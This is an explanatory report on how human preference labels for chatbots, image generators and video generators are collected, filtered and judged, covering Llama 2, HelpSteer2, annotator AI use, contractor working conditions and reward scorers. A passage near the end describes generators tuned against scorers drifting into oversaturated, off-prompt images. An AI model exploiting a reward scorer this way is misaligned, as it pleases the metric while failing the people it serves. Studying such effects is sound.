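In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta described a much larger purchase of about 1.4 million comparisons, which annotators produced in weekly batches for its chatbot. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model and chose one. They also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). They had separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, since a clear answer to someone asking how to make a bomb is helpful but unsafe. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons of the newest version's outputs.

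Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its two reward models. The table shows how often each model predicted the annotator's choice on its own kind of data:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

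When annotators saw almost no difference between two responses, the reward models predicted their choices only slightly better than chance. The models' overall accuracy was close to their accuracy on slight preferences, so a large share of the pairs must have contained responses of similar quality. That share grew over successive batches as the chatbot improved.

The projects described earlier made little use of the strength of a preference in training, but Meta built it into the loss by adding a margin, m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

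loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In the earlier example, the chosen answer scored 0.8 more than the rejected one and the loss was 0.37. With a margin of 1, the same scores give a loss of 0.80, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta found that the margin could make the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

The company also left out every safety comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also find safer responses better. In 35% of the remaining safety pairs, both responses were unsafe, so the chosen one was only the less bad of the two.

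Before collecting comparisons, Meta bought example answers for the chatbot to imitate. Model performance differed markedly depending on which vendor or platform supplied the data, and Meta concluded that buyers should check the data even when they pay a vendor to manage the work. It got better results from a few thousand careful examples than from millions in public datasets, and stopped collecting them after 27,540. When the researchers compared 180 of the human-written answers with the trained model's, the model's were often just as good, so they decided to spend more of the annotators' time on comparisons.

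Meta again collected comparisons in repeated rounds for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that some pairs had a third answer added, an edited version of the chosen one, which ranked above both. Meta also analysed the quality of each round's data to improve its prompts and give annotators specific feedback. It trained the reward model on every comparison collected so far, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a reward model.

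### HelpSteer2: how filtering raises agreement

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full account of how NVIDIA filtered a vendor's labels. For this dataset, about 1,000 US annotators working through Scale AI rated chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored the two responses to each prompt one after the other, which helped keep the scores in proportion to each other.

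In an earlier version of the dataset, only one person rated each response. In this version at least three people did, because the team's first tests suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two. For each response, the team then kept only the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most.

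Suppose the first three scores are 0, 4 and 4, and two extra annotators give 1 and 4. The dataset records only the three scores of 4, which agree perfectly, although two of the five annotators thought the response was poor.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

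| | First annotations | After improvements with the vendor | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

In the final step, the team removed the samples on which helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total. This necessarily raised agreement, without anyone's judgement improving. The larger gain before that is harder to interpret. The vendor clarified the guidelines, for example on whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. But the vendor also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and the team dropped the outlying scores. Altogether, about half of the annotations were left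 out of the dataset.

Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly every response was coherent (the average score was 3.64 out of 4), as in the earlier example with "acceptable" labels.

The resulting labels seem useful. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's 10,681 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the earlier HelpSteer data and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset. However, HelpSteer2 also had newer responses from stronger models, so these results don't separate out the effect of the extra annotators and the filtering. Stiennon's team had found that removing uncertain labels made their reward model worse, so the filtering may not have helped.

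The team also removed prompts that weren't in English or that contained code, because the annotators were not expected to know other languages and had no expertise in coding. NVIDIA later released *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers a wider range of tasks and languages.

### Review compared with better instructions

Researchers can measure how much a vendor's review improves masks by comparing the masks with a reference. For *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) bought 57,648 masks from Mechanical Turk and four annotation companies. 708 crowdworkers and 216 company annotators outlined surgical instruments in 4,050 frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Another 34 reviewers at the companies could correct any of their company's masks before delivery.

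The researchers placed the work through a software company that handles many such projects, so the vendors would be less likely to recognise it as an experiment. This also let the researchers see the masks before and after review, whereas customers normally receive only the corrected version.

About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the money, while the companies delivered no spam. The researchers had accepted only Turk workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, which is stricter than usual, so a good record on the site was not much of a safeguard. Excluding spam, the share of images without a severe error (a missed instrument or a mask where there was no instrument) was more than twice as high for every company as for Mechanical Turk.

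The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same work cost on Mechanical Turk, even though they employed reviewers. The ratio depends partly on the crowdworkers' pay, which the researchers tried to set fairly. But if spam makes a fifth of the images worthless, that alone raises the cost of each usable image by a quarter.

Review improved the annotations very little. With the two more detailed sets of instructions, it left the median Dice score unchanged at two of the companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. It brought no substantial improvement with the shortest instructions either. A median may not reflect corrections to the worst masks, but Rädsch and colleagues also counted severe errors and found that the vast majority remained after review. The more expensive companies didn't have better reviewers.

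Better instructions made far more difference. The researchers wrote three versions and gave each annotator only one of them:

| | Slides | Words | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | Typical cases |
| Extended text | 10 | 446 | Good and bad examples in words, some rare cases |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | The same, with annotated images and more on rare cases |

Annotators who had the illustrated instructions and no review did much better than annotators who had the minimal instructions and review, probably because the reviewers had the same instructions as the annotators. If the slides don't explain whether to mark an instrument that is half hidden, a reviewer has no better basis for deciding than the person who drew the mask.

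Review was more likely to help on some difficult images, such as those where instruments were dark, crossed each other or lay partly behind something. Rädsch and colleagues therefore suggest training a program to find such images and having reviewers check mainly those. This can also catch errors that all the annotators share, which choosing images by low agreement cannot.

These results don't show that a vendor could drop review altogether. The annotators knew that someone would check their work, and might have been less careful otherwise. The researchers also declined to answer the companies' questions about the instructions, to treat them equally. In a normal contract, the vendor would ask about the half-hidden instrument in the first week and pass on the answer. The experiment may therefore overstate how important it is to get the instructions right at the start.

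### Why pictures helped

An earlier study by much of the same team, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), looked more closely at the three kinds of instructions. Longer text alone didn't help. Compared with the minimal version, it left the median Dice score unchanged, and severe errors, which this study defined as masks that scored zero, rose by 0.4% for the median provider. Adding pictures to the longer text reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 13.6% to 52.3%.

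The odds of a severe error with the illustrated instructions were 0.37 times those with minimal text. An error rate of 20%, for example, would fall to about 8.5%. But once annotators had found an instrument, they outlined it no more accurately than with minimal text. The pictures seem to have helped people decide what to mark, especially in poorly lit or crowded images, rather than how to trace it.

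The illustrated version also had about twice as many words as the extended text, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement. But the additional words probably don't explain it either, because going from 168 words to 446 had made no difference.

Professional annotators' odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of crowdworkers. If half of the crowdworkers' masks had severe errors, about 8% of the professionals' would. Adding pictures to the instructions reduced severe errors by a median of 34.4% at the companies but by only 13.6% on Mechanical Turk, perhaps because some crowdworkers don't intend to read the instructions.

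Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating and poor images. They expected both longer text and pictures in the instructions to help, but only the pictures did.

Both studies used surgical images and report 708 Mechanical Turk workers, so they probably share much of their data. They therefore don't count as independent confirmation of each other. Neither tested comparisons of chatbot answers. A picture can show annotators whether a half-hidden instrument counts, but it is less clear what example would show them how much weight to give accuracy compared with tone. The closest equivalent is probably a set of worked comparisons with reasons, like those Stiennon's team used in training.

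### Annotators who submit AI-written work

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, annotators have been able to quickly produce work that looks careful. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words, and received 46 different summaries. To find out whether a person or ChatGPT had written each one, they trained a detector on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on new ones from ChatGPT.

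The detector rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written. At a much stricter threshold, it flagged 15 (33%). The researchers also recorded keystrokes, and the detector flagged none of the five summaries that workers typed entirely by hand. Most of the flagged summaries contained pasted text that didn't come from the abstract. The estimate looks sound for this task, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the lower figure is 20% to 45%.

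A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to discourage the practice on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they divided 720 people into nine groups. With no restrictions, the estimated share of AI-written summaries was 27.6%. It fell to about 16% when the researchers asked people directly not to use AI and also made copying difficult, by disabling it or showing the abstract as an image. A vaguer request to use their own words had little effect. When there was strong evidence that people had used AI, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's website, only 11 of 31 admitted it when asked afterwards.

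The AI-written summaries kept 40.1% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31.2% for human-written ones, but they were also much more alike. That may not matter to a requester who only wants good summaries, but one who wants to know how people summarise does not get the data they paid for. Asking people directly not to use AI also had a drawback, because those who complied wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords.

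More recent figures vary greatly between sites. Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a survey about drones that they ran in summer 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it.

| | When | Site and task | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 33–35% |
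| Xu and Malkin | Summer 2025 | Prolific, opinion survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Summer 2025 | Mechanical Turk, opinion survey | 83.7% |

The Prolific figures don't show that AI use has fallen, because summarising an abstract is more tedious than giving an opinion. The 8% is also only four people out of 50, so the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. The gap between the two sites in 2025 is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

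With copy and paste disabled on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The ban also removed the best evidence of AI use. Speed was not a reliable sign of it. Suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant.

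Many researchers nevertheless treat speed as a warning sign. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiences of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Among the 44, 28 cited unusually fast completion as a sign, and 28 cited an AI-like style. More than half of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but 13.6% kept some without special treatment. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed AI use, so some less experienced researchers had probably missed it.

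All of these studies concern written answers. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better, and then clicks on that response, leaves no text to examine. Using a chatbot this way may do more harm than ordinary carelessness, because annotators who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes. Their majority vote is no more accurate than the chatbot, even though their kappa is high. A buyer who sees agreement jump without any change in the instructions or the task has some reason to worry that annotators are using a chatbot.

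### OpenAI's contractors

The clearest evidence that this happens in commercial work comes from internal documents about OpenAI's contractors, obtained by the journalist Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. Writing the summary first makes it easier to see whether two contractors disagree about the responses or about the request, much as in the summarisation project of 2020. The guidelines are also used to train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

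Using real conversations makes the ratings more relevant to actual use but reduces users' privacy somewhat. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that a model removes personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that some details get through.

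In a second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared a termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts show that some contractors use AI, but not how often. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

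Other contractors review the work and look for AI use. Their instructions forbid GPTZero and every other AI detector because they "are not reliable." Reviewers instead look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation.

The ban on detectors makes sense. When Veselovsky's team tested GPTZero on ten ChatGPT summaries in 2023, it flagged only six. If 80 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, a detector that catches 60% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 5% of honest work will flag 48 AI-written submissions and 46 honest ones. Nearly half of the flagged submissions will therefore be honest. But human reviewers can also mistake honest work for AI-written work, especially when an annotator writes formally or works quickly.

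Reviewers also must not tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because the contractors could then hide it better. This is reasonable from the vendor's point of view, but a wrongly accused contractor can't respond to the specific reasons for the suspicion.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose the worst response, or chose at random, to sabotage the training. Gold items should catch someone who always picks the worst answer, and with enough overlap between annotators, the Dawid-Skene model could even make use of those answers. Random choices on difficult pairs are much harder to detect because honest annotators often disagree on them too.

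### How pay, time limits and unclear metrics affect labels

Poor work can result from the rules of the job rather than dishonesty. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025, most of them employed by vendors, and interviewed 15 of them. The organisers recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so those with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The survey didn't measure label quality, but it shows how the rules can reward bad labels.

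Time limits are the clearest example. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at the vendor Telus described getting five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, and being paid for five minutes even if the check took ten. At $14 an hour, which other Telus workers reported earning, the task pays $1.17, so a worker who spends ten minutes on it earns the equivalent of $7 an hour.

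Comparisons suffer in a similar way. A former worker at Outlier, which Scale AI owns, had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Fact-checking is the easiest step to leave out, and a reviewer with the same time limit is unlikely to notice. About a third of respondents said they skipped tasks every week because the time was too short. Skipping may be the honest choice, but it leaves the longest and hardest tasks to people who are willing to guess.

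Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in the job completely clear. Some had work rejected without learning why, so they couldn't improve. The former Outlier worker, an expert in business, had a response marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. Managers suggested doing more good work to raise the average instead of appealing. A vendor that handles appeals this way teaches its experts to give the answer the reviewer expects, which raises agreement even when the reviewer is wrong.

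Accuracy targets can have the same effect. A worker at another vendor, GlobalLogic, said that raters had to be 97% accurate, though the guidelines didn't cover many of the responses they saw. Two researchers on Stiennon's team agreed about 73% of the time when comparing summaries. If agreement is similarly low in the rating work, nobody can reach 97% by judgement alone, and raters have to learn to predict how their graders will judge a response.

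Lack of training was another common complaint. Only 13% of respondents said they never had to do tasks without adequate training. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised material they weren't qualified to judge until late 2024, when it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't follow the chemistry in an answer can still judge the grammar, so the rating may measure how well the answer reads.

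Requesters control much of this. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that requesters' own practices undermine data quality, and calls for changes in how they design and manage tasks. One fact-checker in the union's survey guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work, and described three or four revisions in quick succession that wasted hundreds of hours. The professional annotators in the 2022 survey also blamed poor instructions.

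Vendors dispute some of the criticism of their pay and conditions. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, includes a Kenyan labeller's complaint that Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, pays around one US cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its pay bands are clear and its hourly rates are at or above the minimum wage wherever it operates. It also said it warns workers about disturbing content, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental-health support. However, an hourly rate only protects workers for the hours they are paid. The former Outlier worker said that on some projects unfinished tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing, which gives workers a strong reason to submit something before the deadline, whether or not it is right.

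## Human ratings of generated images and video, 2022 to 2026

Text-to-image generators make pictures from written prompts. Many different pictures could suit a prompt such as "a panda bear as a mad scientist", so developers of these generators, like chatbot developers, have no single correct answer to check outputs against. When generators such as Stable Diffusion spread in 2022, however, developers still relied heavily on automatic scores to compare them.

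### Automatic scores that disagreed with people

The main score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real photographs, using the mean and spread of features that an image-recognition network extracts from each set. A lower score is better. FID ignores the prompts, so a realistic dog can improve a generator's score even if the prompt was for a cat. Another common score, CLIP similarity, measures how well an image fits its prompt, using a model trained to match pictures with captions. It does little to detect visual errors such as a hand with six fingers.

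In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues ran three image generators at three settings of "guidance", which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Experts ranked the nine resulting images for each of 100 photo captions. The nine versions' win rates in these rankings correlated at −0.90 with their win rates by FID, so the experts tended to prefer versions that FID rated worse. This is probably because high guidance makes images more vivid than ordinary photographs, and people like vivid images. Guidance may explain most of the result, since the nine versions came from only three models.

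*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared six image generators and found almost no relation between FID and human rankings (a rank correlation of 0.09). CLIP did better, at 0.60, but ranked a model first that people ranked fourth. The paper's reward model, also called ImageReward, ranked all six in the same order as people did, which had a 1 in 720 chance of happening at random. However, the researchers did the human ranking themselves, using the rules they had written for the annotators whose labels trained the model.

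### How the main datasets were collected

Kirstain's team built a web application where people could generate images for fun. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or called a tie. The application replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team banned people who judged too fast. In a pilot, agreement was better with two images and a tie option than with two images and no tie option, or with four images.

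Xu's team instead hired annotators through a labelling company and first tested how closely they agreed with researchers. Annotators rated each image from 1 to 7 on realism, overall quality and how well it matched the prompt, ticked boxes for faults such as distorted bodies, and then ranked all the images for each prompt. Inspectors checked every annotation.

*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (2023) began the Human Preference Score (HPS) series by training a scorer on choices that users of Stability AI's Discord server had already made. The latest version, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), adds newer generators and about 58,000 photographs as examples of high quality. Its annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing would pass about once in 170 tries, but someone who matched the artists 80% of the time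 would fail more than a third of the time.

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset of human feedback on images from Pick-a-Pic. Annotators clicked on faulty regions, marked the words in the prompt that the image did not match, and scored each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality. The work took about 3,000 hours, or around 200 seconds per annotation.

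| Dataset | Size | Who judged | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 training pairs | 4,375 users | Better of two, or a tie | Experts matched users 68.0% of the time (ties count half) |
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs | Trained annotators | Rate, then rank 4 to 9 images | 65.3% between two annotators |
| HPS, version 1 | About 25,000 choices | Discord users | Best of a set | – |
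| HPS, version 2 | About 798,000 choices | Recruited annotators | Better of two | 59.9% |
| HPS, version 3 | 1.17 million pairs | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Better of two (Midjourney: best of four) | 76.5% |
| RichHF-18K | About 18,000 images | 27 trained annotators, three per image | Mark faults, give four scores | All three within one point on about 85% of images |

The two HPS figures presumably measure agreement between pairs of annotators, because ten people choosing at random would average 62% on the consensus measure, more than version 2's 59.9%. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.20 for version 2 and 0.53 for version 3. Better screening may explain part of the increase, but version 3 also covers a wider range of quality, and it is easy to choose between a fine photograph and a poor generated image.

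For training, Ma and colleagues kept only the annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%. If that is the share of annotators who chose the same image, the vote had to be unanimous, since 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. The scorer would then have been trained on hardly any pairs on which people's tastes differ.

### A beautiful picture that ignores the prompt

One of the prompts in RichHF-18K is "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse". Annotators marked "two", "watering" and "greenhouse" as wrong in the image they saw. Suppose that image A has similar faults, with a single cat among roses in glowing evening light. Image B has both cats, the watering can and the greenhouse, but the lighting is flat. Everyone who sees them gives the same scores:

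| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 5 | 3 |
| Match to the prompt | 2 | 5 |
| Words the image gets wrong | two, watering, greenhouse | none |

If a person gives beauty a weight of w and matching the prompt a weight of 1 − w, A scores 2 + 3w and B scores 5 − 2w, so A scores higher when w is above 0.6. Someone who wants a desktop background may well choose A, while someone illustrating a story about two cats needs B.

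Suppose 60% of people choose A over B. A reward model trained on their choices will score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time, although nobody disagreed about what either picture shows. A developer who sees only the choices can't tell that A needs another cat, because the choices would look the same if B had lost over a mangled paw.

Researchers can set the weights in advance with written rules. ImageReward's instructions usually put realism and harmlessness above match to the prompt, but favour an image that clearly matches better if it is only slightly lacking in the other two. By that rule, B should win. Such rules apply the researchers' weights instead of the users'. Pick-a-Pic lets users apply their own weights. It also records who made each choice, so researchers can model individual tastes, as *Personalize at Test Time*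 (2026) does for the 631 most active users.

Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, the scorer trained on Pick-a-Pic, often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, at times at the expense of matching the prompt. Liang's team compared its scores with the separate ratings in RichHF-18K and found correlations of 0.35 for match to the prompt, 0.13 for beauty and 0.01 for plausibility. A high PickScore was therefore almost no evidence that an image was free of defects such as extra fingers. The test somewhat disadvantages PickScore, which learned to compare images made from the same prompt, because the correlations run across different prompts. Liang's own model, trained on the separate ratings, reached 0.69 for plausibility.

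That model was much worse at finding the wrong words. It identified only about a third of the words that annotators had marked, and nearly four in ten of the words it flagged were ones that annotators had not marked.

### How well scorers predict new choices

The table shows how often each scorer picked the same image as people on four test sets, as Ma and colleagues report it:

| Test set | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
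|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 61.2% | 65.7% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 61.1% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 72.8% |
| HPS version 2 | 65.1% | 74.0% | 79.8% | 77.6% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| HPS version 3 | 48.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 76.9% |

The rows aren't comparable. On Pick-a-Pic, a scorer gets half a point if it predicts a tie and the user doesn't, or the reverse, and a random baseline reaches 56.8%. ImageReward scores 65.1% on its own test, about the rate at which two of its annotators agree.

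Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% accuracy superhuman because experts scored 68.0%. The difference is about a dozen pairs out of 500. The experts, who were the researchers' friends and colleagues, also had to guess what a stranger wanted from a prompt, while PickScore was trained on more than half a million choices by such users. The comparison is better evidence that outsiders are a poor substitute for the person who wrote the prompt.

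HPSv3's lead on the newest test set seems to come mostly from its larger underlying model, Qwen2-VL, rather than from better labels. Qwen2-VL is a vision-language model (a language model that can also process images). When Ma's team trained a scorer built on CLIP under the same conditions, it reached only 63.5%, less than the older PickScore. HPSv3 also predicts a range for each image's score instead of a single number, to allow for unreliable labels. This raised accuracy by 0.6 points on its own test set and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

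### What video adds

Comparing two videos takes longer than comparing two images because annotators have to watch both clips, and some faults appear only in motion. For example, a hand may look fine in every frame but pass through a cup as it moves. Annotators also have to weigh how much happens in a clip against how few faults it has.

*GenRM-Flow* (2026) describes a dataset of human judgements about motion alone. For each of 7,170 prompts, the researchers made one video with each of six to eight generators, chosen from ten that included Kling 3.0 and Sora. Forty trained annotators watched pairs of the resulting 48,757 videos and chose the one with better overall motion. The researchers then removed pairs with low agreement and balanced the rest across subjects and generators, which left 84,597 pairs.

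Long videos take much longer to compare. In another dataset, *FIRM-Video* (2026), the median clip lasts 3.3 seconds. If the clips in *GenRM-Flow* were that short, one person would need about 155 hours to watch every pair in the final set once. With one-minute clips it would take 2,820 hours, not counting replays or checks by a second annotator. However, ratings of three-second clips can't show whether a character still has the same face a minute later.

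Rating each quality separately costs even more. According to *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), Video-Bench has four people rate each of 8,799 videos on nine qualities, which makes almost 317,000 ratings. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a cheaper compromise for 64,390 pairs. Five professional annotators score each video from 1 to 3 for match to the prompt, motion and visual quality. These scores are weighted 2, 2 and 1, and the video with the higher total wins. A video that scores 3, 2 and 2 gets 12 points and beats one with better visual quality that scores 2, 2 and 3, which gets 11. The weights are debatable, but they are written down, and a developer can change them without paying for new labels.

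*DenseDPO* (2025) reports that annotators giving an overall preference between two clips tend to choose a slow clip without visible faults over a lively one with some. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but generators make most of their visible mistakes in fast movement, so a reward model trained on these choices can learn that less movement is better. *DenseDPO* checked how often reward models scored a single frame, repeated for the length of the video, above the original video, and concluded that the models inherit the annotators' bias.

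### Tuning generators on the scorers

The simplest way to use a scorer is to generate many images and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain's team generated 100 images per prompt, and people preferred the one PickScore scored highest to an ordinary image from the same generator 71.4% of the time. Generating so many images is slow and leaves the generator unchanged, so developers also train generators to produce high-scoring images.

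Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, 40 in Xu's experiments. ImageReward's scores separated good images from bad ones after about 30 steps. Xu and colleagues therefore scored the image at a random late step and adjusted the generator directly to raise that score, while continuing some ordinary training to stop the images from drifting. On real users' prompts, people preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's 58.8% of the time.

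Liang and colleagues tuned Muse, a Google image generator, on its own most plausible images. They generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts and kept the best one if their scoring model rated it above a threshold. Six people then compared images from the tuned and original versions on 100 new prompts. They judged the tuned version more plausible in 52% of cases and less plausible in 17%, and saw no real difference in the rest. They compared only plausibility, so the test doesn't show whether the images became duller. The scoring model can also locate faults within an image, so Muse can redraw a hand, for example, and leave the rest unchanged.

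Training a generator further to raise its scores from a scorer can make its images worse, as Stiennon's team found with summaries. Xu and colleagues also tested RAFT, a method that repeatedly trains a generator on its own highest-scoring images. People preferred the retrained generator's images to the original's 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

Some of the resulting faults follow recognisable patterns. Ma's team repeatedly picked the highest-scoring image, partly covered it with noise and had the generator redraw it. When the team used PickScore to score the images, colours became oversaturated and the images drifted from the prompt. The guidance experiment showed that people like vivid images, but a program that keeps maximising a mild preference for strong colour produces garish ones. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the images chosen with HPSv3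 to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. Ma's team developed HPSv3 and ran this test itself. HPSv3 presumably also has biases that four rounds of redrawing were too few to reveal.

For video, some developers now reward a specific quality instead of general preference. *PhyMotion* (2026) rewards physically plausible human movement. In pairwise comparisons, its generator got an Elo rating (a chess-style score) of 1621, against 1427 for the generator Wan 1.3B, which corresponds to winning about 75% of the time. The annotators were the laboratory's own research assistants, so an outside test would be more convincing. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026) uses a program that detects people in images as the reward. Its researchers tested this reward on pairs where at least four of five annotators agreed, which leaves out the closest calls. This filter is also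 weaker than it sounds, since five people choosing at random would pass it 37.5% of the time.

### Vision-language models as judges

HPSv3 needed over a million human choices. A developer can instead give a general vision-language model two images and instructions, and ask which image is better. How well this works depends heavily on the question.

Models are good judges of narrow questions with a checkable answer. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) examines whether the order in which a prompt mentions things wrongly affects where they appear in the image. Experts labelled 2,400 outputs, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with them at a kappa of 0.81. Three other models scored between 0.47 and 0.72, so a developer should test a judge against human labels before relying on it.

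Questions of degree are harder to judge. For *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three models judged which of two images expressed a cultural value more strongly, or whether they were about the same. Two people agreed 54% of the time (a kappa of 0.30), and two models 74% of the time (0.55). But the best model, Gemini, reached a kappa of only 0.30 with the human majority, and the other two reached 0.12 and 0.14. The models' majority vote reached only 0.15, because the other two made the same mistake and outvoted Gemini.

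The models and people disagreed mostly about ties. The human majority rated 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while the models' majority rated only 5 that way. When people chose an image, the models chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. A developer could put some trust in such a judge when the difference between two images is large, but it will also report differences that most people don't see. On the simpler question of whether an image expressed a value, the automated method agreed with human reviewers with a kappa of 0.65.

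These results also weaken the common argument that model judges can be trusted when two of them give the same ranking. *VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether generators follow visual instructions, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Their scores differed somewhat but ranked the generators identically, and *VIF-Bench* concludes that its results are unlikely to reflect either judge's own preferences. The judges don't seem to have favoured their own companies' generators, since Gemini gave Google's Nano Banana Pro a lower average (6.80) than GPT-5 did (7.13), and both ranked it below two OpenAI generators. But identical rankings can't rule out a preference that both judges share and people don't.

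## What disagreement and bias show about preference labels, 2022 to 2026

In the carefully supervised projects of 2020 and 2022, two people comparing the same outputs disagreed about a quarter of the time. What a developer should do about this depends on why they disagree, and a single round of votes doesn't reveal the reason. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose answer A over answer B. Random error, real differences in taste and a lack of any preference could each produce this result:

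| | How people choose | Same choice if asked again | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | A is better, and everyone picks it 60% of the time | 52% | Collect more votes and choose A |
| Real differences | 60 people always prefer A and 40 always prefer B | 100% | Keep a record of both tastes |
| No preference | 20 people always prefer A and 80 pick at random | 60% | Rely on the 20 |

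In all three cases, two randomly chosen people agree about 52% of the time, so kappa and similar measures can't distinguish the cases. Asking the same people again would at least reveal real differences. Actual datasets presumably contain all three.

### Random error

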